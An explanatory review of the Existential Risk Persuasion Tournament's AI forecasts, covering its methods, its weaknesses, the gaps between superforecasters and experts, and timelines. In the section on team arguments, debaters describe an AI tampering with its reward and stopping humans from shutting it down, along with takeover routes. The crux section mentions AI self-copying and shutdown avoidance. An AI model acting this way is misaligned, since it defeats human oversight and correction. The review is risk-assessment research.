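# What the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts say about AI risk: the 2023 EA Forum analyses

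## How the tournament produced its AI forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting exercise on threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), led by Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, ran it from June to October 2022. Half the participants were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately on short-run questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics, in the tournaments of Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. The rest were experts on a specific threat or on existential risk in general. Below, "domain expert" means an XPT expert on AI.

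Karger, who is also an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, explained the motive for the tournament in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The philosopher Toby Ord had just published his personal odds of various catastrophes in *The Precipice*, and many people were citing them because they had nothing better. Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group believed about such risks.

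The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) released the tournament's results in July 2023 as a working paper of more than 750 pages. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), FRI also promised shorter posts on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Five of these concern AI, including an overview, a post on AI risk that FRI wrote with Rose Hadshar, and a post on AI timelines, meaning estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. The other two use the tournament's forecasts in models of those timelines, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model and the Direct Approach model of the research group Epoch. FRI cut a sixth post, on the expected shape of AI progress. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published a journal version of the main paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

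### Who took part

Tetlock's team began recruiting with an open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. Pay ranged from $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. FRI also wrote to academic labs, companies and think tanks. More than 500 people expressed interest, and two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, with a third person to settle disagreements. Karger calls the result a convenience sample.

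FRI has given inconsistent figures for the two groups. On its series page, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and in the AI posts, it counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, for a total of 169 forecasters. But the table of AI risk forecasts in Hadshar's post includes answers from 88 superforecasters, eight more than that count.

The posts evidently swapped the numbers of superforecasters and experts who started the tournament. *Deep Analysis*, a comparison of the paper's versions by the AI model Claude, quotes a footnote from the journal article: 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages. A commenter on FRI's announcement cites dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Those rates fit 89 superforecasters and 80 experts at the start. If 80 superforecasters and 89 experts had started, the rates would have been 10% and 56%.

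| Group | Started | Completed all stages | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 89 | 72 | 19% |
| Experts, all fields | 80 | 39 | 51% |
| Total | 169 | 111 | 34% |

The risk table includes 88 superforecasters, but only 72 stayed to the end, so FRI kept the answers of people who left early. About 30 of the 80 experts were AI experts.

### The four stages

In the first stage, participants worked alone and could not see each other's forecasts. Of the 59 questions, 14 were about existential risks themselves, and everyone had to answer those. The other 45 were about shorter-run topics, such as spending on the largest AI training run. Each participant received a random subset of these and could choose to answer more. For quantities rather than probabilities, participants gave forecasts at five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

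FRI then put superforecasters into teams with other superforecasters, and experts into teams with experts from all the fields, to discuss the questions and revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members argued and revised again (Clancy 2023, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*). In the last stage, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could update once more.

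Participants had to explain their forecasts throughout the tournament, and they wrote more than five million words in total. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and FRI paid the winners cash prizes. Each team also wrote a joint rationale summarizing its members' main arguments. The arguments about AI in Hadshar's post come from those rationales.

### What the AI risk questions asked

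For the AI catastrophe question, participants estimated how likely AI was to cause the death of more than 10% of humans within a five-year period. For the AI extinction question, they estimated the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". They gave both estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. These definitions make both XPT questions narrower than Ord's term "existential catastrophe", which means "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". If AI systems took permanent control of the world and left nearly everyone alive, Ord could count that as an existential catastrophe, but both XPT questions would resolve as "no".

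### Scoring against outcomes, and against other people

For questions that resolve in 2024 or 2030, FRI could wait for the outcomes before paying bonuses. It held grant money in escrow for both years and tied the bonuses to a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Squared error is a standard example. If a forecaster thinks an event is 30% likely and reports 30%, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If she reports 10% instead, it rises to 0.25.

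Such a rule gives forecasters little incentive to be accurate on the 2030 AI risk questions. No one can collect a bonus after human extinction, and if no catastrophe occurs, the squared-error penalty is 0.0001 for a forecast of 1% and almost zero for a forecast of 0.01%, so a hundredfold disagreement barely changes anyone's bonus.

For forecasts about the years after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) had argued for this method shortly before the tournament. Ordinary tournaments depend on accuracy feedback, which comes slowly or never in this field, so the paper recommended that organizers also measure how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. On each long-run risk question, participants gave their own probability and then predicted what the superforecasters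 and the experts would each say.

In a simplified, invented example of how the reward works, Ana puts the chance of some disaster by 2100 at 4%. She guesses that the superforecasters' median will be 2% and the experts' 8%. The medians turn out to be 3% and 10%, so her guesses are off by one and two percentage points. Ben also puts the chance at 4%, but he guesses medians of 6% and 7%, so he is off by three points on each. Ana gets the better score, and she would have scored the same if her own forecast had been 40% instead of 4%.

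If a forecaster expects superforecasters to reason well, her best estimate of their answer should be close to her best estimate of the truth. The choice of group matters a great deal. Karger said that a person asked to predict a random New Yorker's view of a complex topic might sensibly answer 50%. He and his co-authors tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, in three groups of 500. One group had no incentive, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two groups with incentives did about equally well, and both beat the group without one. The trial used short-run questions with checkable answers, so it supports the method's use for forecasts about 2100 only indirectly.

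Participants' own long-run beliefs, on which FRI's report mainly relies, were "unincentivised", in Karger's word. Participants were paid for their guesses about other people's answers. Making those guesses may have led them to think harder about their own answers too, but the headline figures for 2100 are closer to replies in a long and careful survey than to bets. Hadshar counts incentives among the XPT's advantages over expert surveys and describes the results as the first incentivized public forecasts of AI extinction risk from superforecasters, which is too strong for the 2050 and 2100 forecasts.

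FRI also treats a high reciprocal score as a possible sign of skill, which matters because high scorers gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar's main reason for caution is that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so the score may partly measure how well they know one another.

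### Medians and the postmortem survey

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) summarizes each group by its median, the middle answer. With probabilities this small, a mean would mostly reflect a few outliers. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, but one of them initially answered 21.9%. Spread over 88 people, that answer adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the mean, some 2,500 times the median. Later evidence supports using medians, at least for short-run questions. FRI reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong ...?* that the median forecast beat individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation on the 38 questions with known outcomes. But the median doesn't show how much people in a group disagreed. FRI's confidence intervals describe uncertainty about the median, which can be much smaller than the forecasters'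 uncertainty about the future.

After the tournament, from November 2022 to February 2023, FRI ran a one-off postmortem survey without incentives. The survey collected estimates of risk from pathogens, which the main tournament had left out because FRI's funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens might spread dangerous information. It also added conditional questions, absent from the main tournament, on how likely extinction would be if artificial general intelligence or transformative AI arrived by 2070. Like an intake survey before it, it asked participants how they would divide money and researchers among the different risks.

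Seventy-eight superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered the conditional questions, so Hadshar compares their answers with only their own tournament forecasts. The wording still differs, since the survey asked for "the probability of human extinction" without the threshold of 5,000 survivors or any mention of AI as the cause.

### Weaknesses in execution

More than half the experts left before the tournament ended. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this was a big problem for measuring whether people changed their minds, since experts who would have done so may have been among those who quit. He worried less about the overall risk figures, because participants had already given independent forecasts. That is reasonable, but the experts who left might have ended up with different numbers had they stayed.

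Participants have also complained about the quality of the work. One remembered colleagues who rated an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. He or she also remembered a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. Another participant said that he wasn't a superforecaster but had apparently been counted as one, though he was unsure how FRI had classified him, and that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. A third, who said he was not an academic, a superforecaster or qualified in any other way, was admitted and gave up during the second stage. These are anecdotes, but they don't fit well with the screening that FRI describes.

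Karger read the discussions as they happened, and he agrees that their quality varied. Some were excellent, and some resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He replies that critics could make this criticism of any study of busy people, and that the XPT got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than earlier studies of these risks. In FRI's follow-up project, 22 people on opposite sides of the AI question spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on AI alone and still hardly converged. This gives his reply some support, because it makes it unlikely that shallow discussion was the whole reason few people changed their minds in the XPT.

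The number of questions made it harder to discuss each one in depth. One superforecaster wrote that the persuasion effort was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and would have preferred to argue about a few central disputes, such as when AI would become dangerous if its goals were wrong. The organizers had asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 questions each and encouraged them to look at more. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announcement, another participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details in the meantime. Karger concedes part of the criticism, calling it a flaw that FRI collected too few repeat forecasts on the 45 shorter-run questions to tell whether the groups converged.

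The format of the questions may also have affected the forecasts. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when FRI asked in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when it asked in odds, with different example probabilities beside each version. An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the employee gave no measurement in the reply. Participants also saw seven earlier estimates of AI risk in the question materials, four of which were exactly 5%.

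The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, took up several of these points in *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024). According to *Deep Analysis*, The Unjournal criticized the lack of training for participants in its summary, although the recruitment call had promised a training module. It also objected to the aggregation methods, said the confidence intervals did not properly capture uncertainty, and questioned whether the authors had dealt adequately with dropout and with anchoring on the earlier estimates. The authors did not respond to The Unjournal in writing.

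In their journal article, Karger and colleagues compare the XPT with the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgments over several rounds, usually without knowing who said what. The XPT did not guarantee anonymity after the first stage, and they concede that this "may have been a mistake", since people change their minds more easily in private. At least one participant, by contrast, complained that it was hard to feel any connection with a team of a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames".

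## How far superforecasters and AI experts differed on catastrophe and extinction

Neither group thought AI was likely to kill a large share of humanity by 2100, but the AI experts' median estimates were several times higher than the superforecasters'. Hadshar reports the medians below. The last two rows give the superforecasters' figures for nuclear war.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
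|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | Domain experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | Domain experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

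The experts' median forecast for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only 8 times for 2100. In percentage points, though, the gap widens from 0.02 to 2.6. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the ratio matters more in a cost-benefit calculation, because expected damage rises in proportion to the probability. Percentage points matter more to someone who wants to keep a risk below a fixed level, such as 5%. Hadshar inaccurately puts the experts' 2100 forecasts at "around four times" the superforecasters' for catastrophe and around ten times for extinction. The ratios of the medians are 5.6 and 7.9, so the groups disagreed about catastrophe almost as much as about extinction.

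Superforecasters also disagreed enormously with one another. In the tournament data, their highest estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 is about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate.

The gap narrowed somewhat during discussion. In the first stage, the median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 6% among the experts and 0.5% among the superforecasters. By the end, the experts had halved their median to 3%. Karger puts little weight on this change because it is statistically significant only if the forecasts are treated as independent, and people who argue in teams influence each other's forecasts. He also thinks growing attention to AI safety at the time may have reassured the experts.

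### AI compared with nuclear war

Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but they thought AI more likely to cause extinction. Their median extinction forecast divided by their median catastrophe forecast is about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear war. Roughly speaking, they apparently thought an AI catastrophe much more likely to kill everyone.

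Superforecasters put extinction risk from AI at three times nuclear risk for 2050 and five times for 2100, though Hadshar describes the difference in both years as "roughly an order of magnitude". For 2030, they rated nuclear extinction ten times as likely as AI extinction. Toby Ord gave 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, a ratio of a hundred, although Hadshar writes that he agrees with the superforecasters on the ratios between risks, if not on their size. Ord's ratio of nuclear to natural risks, ten to one, is closer to theirs.

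Despite their low estimates of AI risk, superforecasters wanted to spend heavily on reducing it. In the intake and postmortem surveys, both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk and of 100 new researchers' time. FRI also asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Both groups again gave AI the largest share, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave more to nuclear war than to AI.

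Hadshar suggests that forecasters saw AI as underfunded at the margin, even if superforecasters thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall. That fits the answers, but a simpler explanation for how they divided the $10,000 is that it was for reducing existential risk, and both groups had rated AI as more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. A superforecaster who cared most about extinction could favor AI without thinking it received too little money.

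### Forecasters who predicted others well

The fifth of experts with the best reciprocal scores gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088%. For catastrophe, the medians were 3% for these experts and 1.82% for these superforecasters, much closer together than the medians for the full groups.

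However, the expert figure is the median of only five answers, so it is one person's answer. Superforecasters may have scored well because they knew one another's views, and the five experts may have scored well because they knew how superforecasters think. People familiar with that community may share its views on AI without being any better at judging AI.

Karger and colleagues report in their journal article that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. This would lower their scores even if they were right about AI. These participants also made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The article's possible explanation is that people look for confirming evidence more freely when no result can embarrass them. But the same pattern would appear if these participants had good reasons to think that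 AI would become dangerous only after several decades.

### What the teams argued about

Much of the debate was about how an AI could kill so many people. Forecasters with higher estimates mentioned engineered pathogens, nuclear war caused by military AI, attacks on supply chains, and technologies that nobody has thought of yet. They added that an AI able to do its own research might keep improving itself until it could use such methods, and that one careless developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

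Skeptics replied that an AI could not achieve much through intelligence alone. They argued that it would need many laboratory experiments to make a new pathogen, and perhaps the cooperation of the people it meant to kill. The world's armed forces would try to stop it from taking over mines, chip supply chains and robot factories. Skeptics also said that AI might help people develop countermeasures to bioweapons.

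Skeptics also doubted that AI could bring the population below 5,000. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples. Another said that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote tribes than to exterminate the world's raccoons. Some forecasters answered that an AI could kill everyone without hunting them down, for example by reducing the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or by cooling the planet to suit its computers.

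The point about remote populations is a good argument against scenarios of deliberate extermination, but it has little bearing on catastrophe, since 10% of humanity could die without anyone in the Sahara being in danger. It has even less bearing on a loss of control that most people survive. It also explains little of the gap between the two groups, who disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. If superforecasters had given low numbers mainly because they expected remote survivors, their catastrophe estimates would have been close to the experts'. The experts' median for extinction was 25% of their median for catastrophe, not far from the superforecasters' 18%.

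The teams also disagreed about whether an AI would have any reason to harm people. Skeptics thought it might see humans as harmless, look for resources in space, or prefer to control people rather than kill them. But one team's AI expert argued that an AI built to maximize a reward might find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. People who noticed would want to reprogram the AI or shut it down, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to stop them first. This could happen without malice, but only if the AI treated the reward as its goal and was powerful enough to resist people.

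On misalignment, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, optimists expected safety research to keep growing and AI systems to help keep one another in check. Pessimists said that safety research was falling behind. One team cited a 2022 contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, in which forecasters underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the one most related to safety, though the team called this an isolated data point.

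Finally, the teams disagreed about how much power people would give to AI. One wrote, "A human will always be kept in the loop." Another saw no reason to let AI control nuclear weapons, because faster decisions would add risk without any benefit. Others replied that armed forces were already looking for ways to decide faster, and that people would hand over important systems for convenience. Optimists expected governments to regulate AI if it became dangerous, while pessimists doubted that they could.

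### Explanations for the gap

The expert group may have included an unusual number of people who were already worried about AI. About 42% of experts across all fields had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement suggested that the experts who joined may also be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, because most experts would find it odd to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world. The commenter contrasted them with superforecasters, for whom tournaments are a familiar hobby.

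Karger replies that selection could work in either direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters told him they declined because they thought the experts were wrong, so the superforecasters who joined may have been more worried than most. He also notes that the experts' estimates resemble those from earlier surveys. This is weak support, because worried people may be more likely to answer those surveys too, and only 17% of the AI researchers invited to a 2022 survey responded.

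Nuclear experts put extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure. The ratio for AI was nearly the same. Ties to effective altruism don't easily explain the nuclear experts' higher figure, since Ord, a prominent member of the movement, gave only 0.1% for nuclear existential catastrophe. On natural risks such as asteroids, experts and superforecasters gave almost identical answers, about 0.004%, so the experts were not simply exaggerating every small probability. Experts may worry more about their own subject because they know more about it or because people tend to study what already worries them, but the XPT can't distinguish between these explanations.

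Anchoring may also explain the gap. A commenter on Hadshar's post thinks the experts were reluctant to stray far from 5%, the most common figure on the list of earlier estimates that FRI supplied. But superforecasters saw the same list, so anchoring explains the gap only if they resisted it better, which the commenter believes but offers no direct evidence for. If the list influenced them as well, it probably pulled their estimates up, and the gap would have been wider without it. One participant who gave 22% for AI extinction suspected that anchoring had instead held estimates down, because many people treated Ord's 10% as the extreme position and hesitated to go above it.

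Estimates in the survey of the public fell sharply when FRI asked for odds instead of percentages, which raises doubts about every figure in the table. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. When FRI later removed the rarest events from the examples shown with the question, several people chose the lowest number still shown. They may have meant only that the risk was very small.

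Superforecasters and experts could be less sensitive to the format, but as of September 2024 FRI had not run the experiment on them. A commenter pointed out that a smaller effect could still be enormous. For example, superforecasters' estimates might fall a thousandfold and experts' ten thousandfold. That would almost close the gap. If both fell by the same factor, the ratio would not change, but both groups would be far less worried than their percentages suggest.

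Readers of Hadshar's post also argued about which kind of expertise matters more. One said that extinction by hostile AI would involve a struggle between AI and humanity, which makes it partly a geopolitical question. This reader argued that superforecasters have a good record on geopolitics, while people who build language models have no special knowledge of weapons or war. Another replied that geopolitical forecasters can look at many similar past events, whereas AI is technical and the dangerous systems do not exist yet. Both points are reasonable, and short-run results have not settled the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that accuracy on short-run questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk.

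Not all successful forecasters give low estimates. The forecasting group Samotsvety, which has done well in competitions, put the chance of an AI takeover at 25%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 2.13% or 0.38%, because an AI could take over without killing 10% of humanity, let alone all but 5,000 people. Some of the difference is probably real disagreement, but we can't tell how much from these numbers.

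Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought that many of his colleagues dismissed recent AI progress as hype. He found this understandable, because someone who followed AI through news headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggerated promises, with success always about 30 years away. He could not get most of them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who didn't see how an AI could understand cause and effect until McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become.

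### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

FRI's next project gives reason to doubt that skepticism about AI progress is the main cause of the gap. In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 who were not. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the XPT. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the worried participants.

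The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts, and debating online and in video calls. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, so Karger's estimate of 50 to 100 hours each is too high for many of the worried group.

The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. Yet the skeptics' initial estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10%, while the worried group's was 25%. The definition of existential catastrophe included extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

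By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed. But FRI had chosen people because they disagreed strongly, and such people may be harder to persuade than most. Because of this selection, the gap between 0.12% and 20% also doesn't measure how far apart superforecasters and AI experts are in general.

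FRI also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and change people's minds about the risk by 2100. Of the roughly 40 it tested, the one that would bring the groups closest together was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Skeptics would become more worried if the evaluator found this, and the worried group would become less worried if it didn't. For a typical pair of participants, FRI expected the answer to narrow the gap by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

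The effect is small partly because the skeptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, though it would raise their median estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. It is also hard for any single question to narrow the disagreement much, because if people already knew of one whose answer would probably lead them to agree, they would disagree less today. FRI did not test combinations of answers, which might change minds more, and people may misjudge how they would react to new evidence.

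Each group said it would learn most if people like its own members changed their minds. The skeptics would respond most to superforecasters becoming more worried, and the worried group would respond most to a change in the views of alignment researchers, who study how to give AI the goals its developers intend. Neither group cared nearly as much about the other side's experts. FRI thinks the most likely reason is that people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only when they have learned something important, but it also suggests that part of the dispute is about whose judgment to trust.

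The groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Karger concludes that they disagree mainly about timing. Their answers to another question support him. The median skeptic expected that in 2450 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045.

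But when FRI extended the time limit to a thousand years, it also broadened the question to include the death of half of humanity from misaligned AI, and a fall in human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The skeptics' 30% may therefore include many futures in which people survive but live badly. Their forecasts for 2100 support this reading, since they thought low well-being was more likely than the worried group did if powerful AI came into use and humanity survived. They also gave a 20% chance that coordinated decisions or high costs would prevent wide use of such AI, compared with the worried group's 4%.

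## When forecasters expected advanced AI, and how that affected their risk estimates

In 2022 the tournament's AI experts expected advanced AI by 2046, and the superforecasters expected it by 2060. FRI's figures suggest that this difference explains little of why the experts gave higher estimates of risk, even though an earlier arrival leaves more years this century in which AI could do harm. When both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was still six times the superforecasters'.

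### What FRI asked about timing

FRI asked about powerful AI in several ways, and the answers depended heavily on the wording. For the advanced AI question, participants estimated when the public would first know of a single system able to do four things:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a human
- answer questions well across many fields
- solve interview-level programming problems from APPS, a coding benchmark
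- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less

Participants also gave the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would say by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median for 2100 was about 75%. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would turn 127 that year, so they evidently treated him as a stand-in for informed opinion.

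In the postmortem survey, FRI used its own definitions of AGI and transformative AI (TAI). It counted AGI as having arrived if inexpensive AI could replace human workers completely, or if AI transformed the world just as profoundly in some other way. It defined TAI as any scenario in which world GDP in some year is more than 15% above its previous annual high. That would be an enormous change, since the world economy usually grows by about 3% a year, but FRI's wording did not require AI to be the cause.

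Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports the medians below. The numbers of people who answered are in brackets.

| Event | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median year | 2060 (32–34) | 2046 (9) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% (27–32) | 9% (5) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% (27–32) | 46% (5) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% (27–32) | 87% (5) |
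| AGI by 2070 (postmortem survey) | 13% (78) | 20% (23) |
| TAI, growth definition, by 2070 (postmortem survey) | 3.8% (78) | 15% (23) |

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, so their median of 9% for 2030 could easily have been different. When FRI added experts from other fields, for a total of 12 to 15, the median fell to 3%. The AI experts' longer-term forecasts are more robust, since the larger group gave 45.5% for 2050 and the same median year for advanced AI, 2046.

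Both groups were very unsure when advanced AI would arrive. The superforecasters' 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120 and the AI experts' from 2029 to 2100, so the ranges overlap for 65 years. During the tournament, the superforecasters' answers moved closer together while the AI experts' moved apart. On the Bostrom question, the standard deviation fell by 42% among superforecasters and tripled among AI experts, though one person changing their mind could cause that in a group of five.

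Superforecasters also expected advanced AI much later than other forecasters did. When the tournament closed, the median on the forecasting platform Metaculus was 2028 for a weaker version of AGI and 2040 for a stronger one. Hadshar places the XPT's four tests between those two in difficulty, yet superforecasters expected AI to pass them 20 years after Metaculus users expected the stronger version.

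80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, reports that the superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. It treats the XPT and Metaculus definitions as the same, but according to Hadshar, the XPT question included only some of the criteria in Metaculus's stronger version. The review criticizes Metaculus's definition for not covering long projects or new scientific insights, and the XPT's doesn't cover them either. A system could therefore pass every test in either definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

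### What the teams argued about timing

Much of the disagreement about timing was over how much weight to give the previous two years of AI development. In one team, a few people expected advanced AI within a decade because of the latest language and image models, while others pointed to the field's long record of failed predictions. Hadshar quotes another team as conceding that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

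People who expected AI soon often relied on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger models trained with more computation will reach AGI without a new theoretical breakthrough. Skeptics thought deep learning would need such a breakthrough, that training data might run out, or that the last steps would be the hardest. They also doubted that AI systems could generalize across tasks. Their opponents cited Gato in response, a 2022 DeepMind model that could play games, describe images and control a robot arm.

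Some arguments could support either side. War, for example, might halt AI research or start an arms race that sped it up. Participants who deferred to other people's forecasts could cite Cotra or the inventor Ray Kurzweil for early dates, but skeptics replied that some of Kurzweil's earlier predictions had been wrong and that Metaculus users were too optimistic about AI.

### Answers that don't fit together

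In the postmortem survey, superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that world GDP would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. These forecasts are inconsistent, because any such growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100. The AI experts were much less consistent, with 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100.

Taking medians cannot produce this result on its own. If everyone in a group gives at least as high a probability for 2100 as for 2070, the group's median for 2100 must be at least as high too. Each question had answers from 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts. If the same people answered both, at least one person in each group contradicted themselves by giving a lower probability for 2100 than for 2070.

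The wording probably explains much of this. FRI's 2070 question used the name "transformative AI", but its 2100 question asked only about GDP. Many people may have answered the 2070 question with their own idea of transformative AI in mind and paid little attention to the definition. If so, the experts' 15% is weak evidence of how likely they thought such growth was. But the experts' answers were unstable even on the plain GDP question. The five AI experts who answered it in the tournament and later took the survey had given a median of 25%.

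The answers about AGI are also hard to reconcile. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, but only a 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. AI experts gave 46% and 20%. Bostrom could, however, accept a weaker system than FRI's demanding definition, which required replacing all human labor cheaply.

The samples also differed. To make the comparison fairer, Hadshar recalculated the Bostrom medians using only people who also took the survey, but the survey medians still include dozens of people who never answered the Bostrom question. Tournament participants could choose extra questions, so those who chose the Bostrom question may have been more interested in AI and expected advanced AI sooner.

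FRI also asked whether participants agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. About 38% of superforecasters agreed or strongly agreed, but only about 26% had put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more. Among all experts, the figures were 61% and 36%. The 50-year period ended about two years after the 2070 deadline, at the end of 2072, which is too little extra time to account for the difference.

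### How much of the gap in risk comes from timelines

The survey's conditional questions let readers separate when a forecaster expects AGI to arrive from how dangerous she thinks it would be. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's tournament forecasts.

| Median extinction risk | Superforecasters (78) | Domain experts (21–23) |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI (tournament) | 0.225% | 2% |
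| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2100, if TAI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2200, if TAI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

A person's total risk is an average of the risk with AGI and the risk without it, weighted by how likely she thinks AGI is:

total risk = P(AGI) × risk with AGI + P(no AGI) × risk without AGI

For superforecasters, an overall risk of 0.225%, a 13% chance of AGI and a 1% risk with AGI imply a risk of about 0.11% without AGI. For AI experts, an overall risk of 2%, a 20% chance of AGI and a 6% risk with AGI imply a 1% risk without it.

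If the superforecasters had thought AGI as likely as the experts did, but kept their own estimates of the danger with and without it, their total risk estimate would have been 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.11%, or about 0.29%. That closes less than 4% of the gap between their actual 0.225% and the experts' 2%. Even if they had been certain of AGI by 2070, their total would have been only 1%, half the experts' total. If they had instead kept their own 13% chance of AGI and adopted the experts' estimates of the danger with and without it, their total would have been 1.65%, which closes about 80% of the gap.

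Using TAI instead of AGI gives a similar result. If superforecasters had given TAI the same 15% probability as the experts did, their total risk estimate would have risen to about 0.32%.

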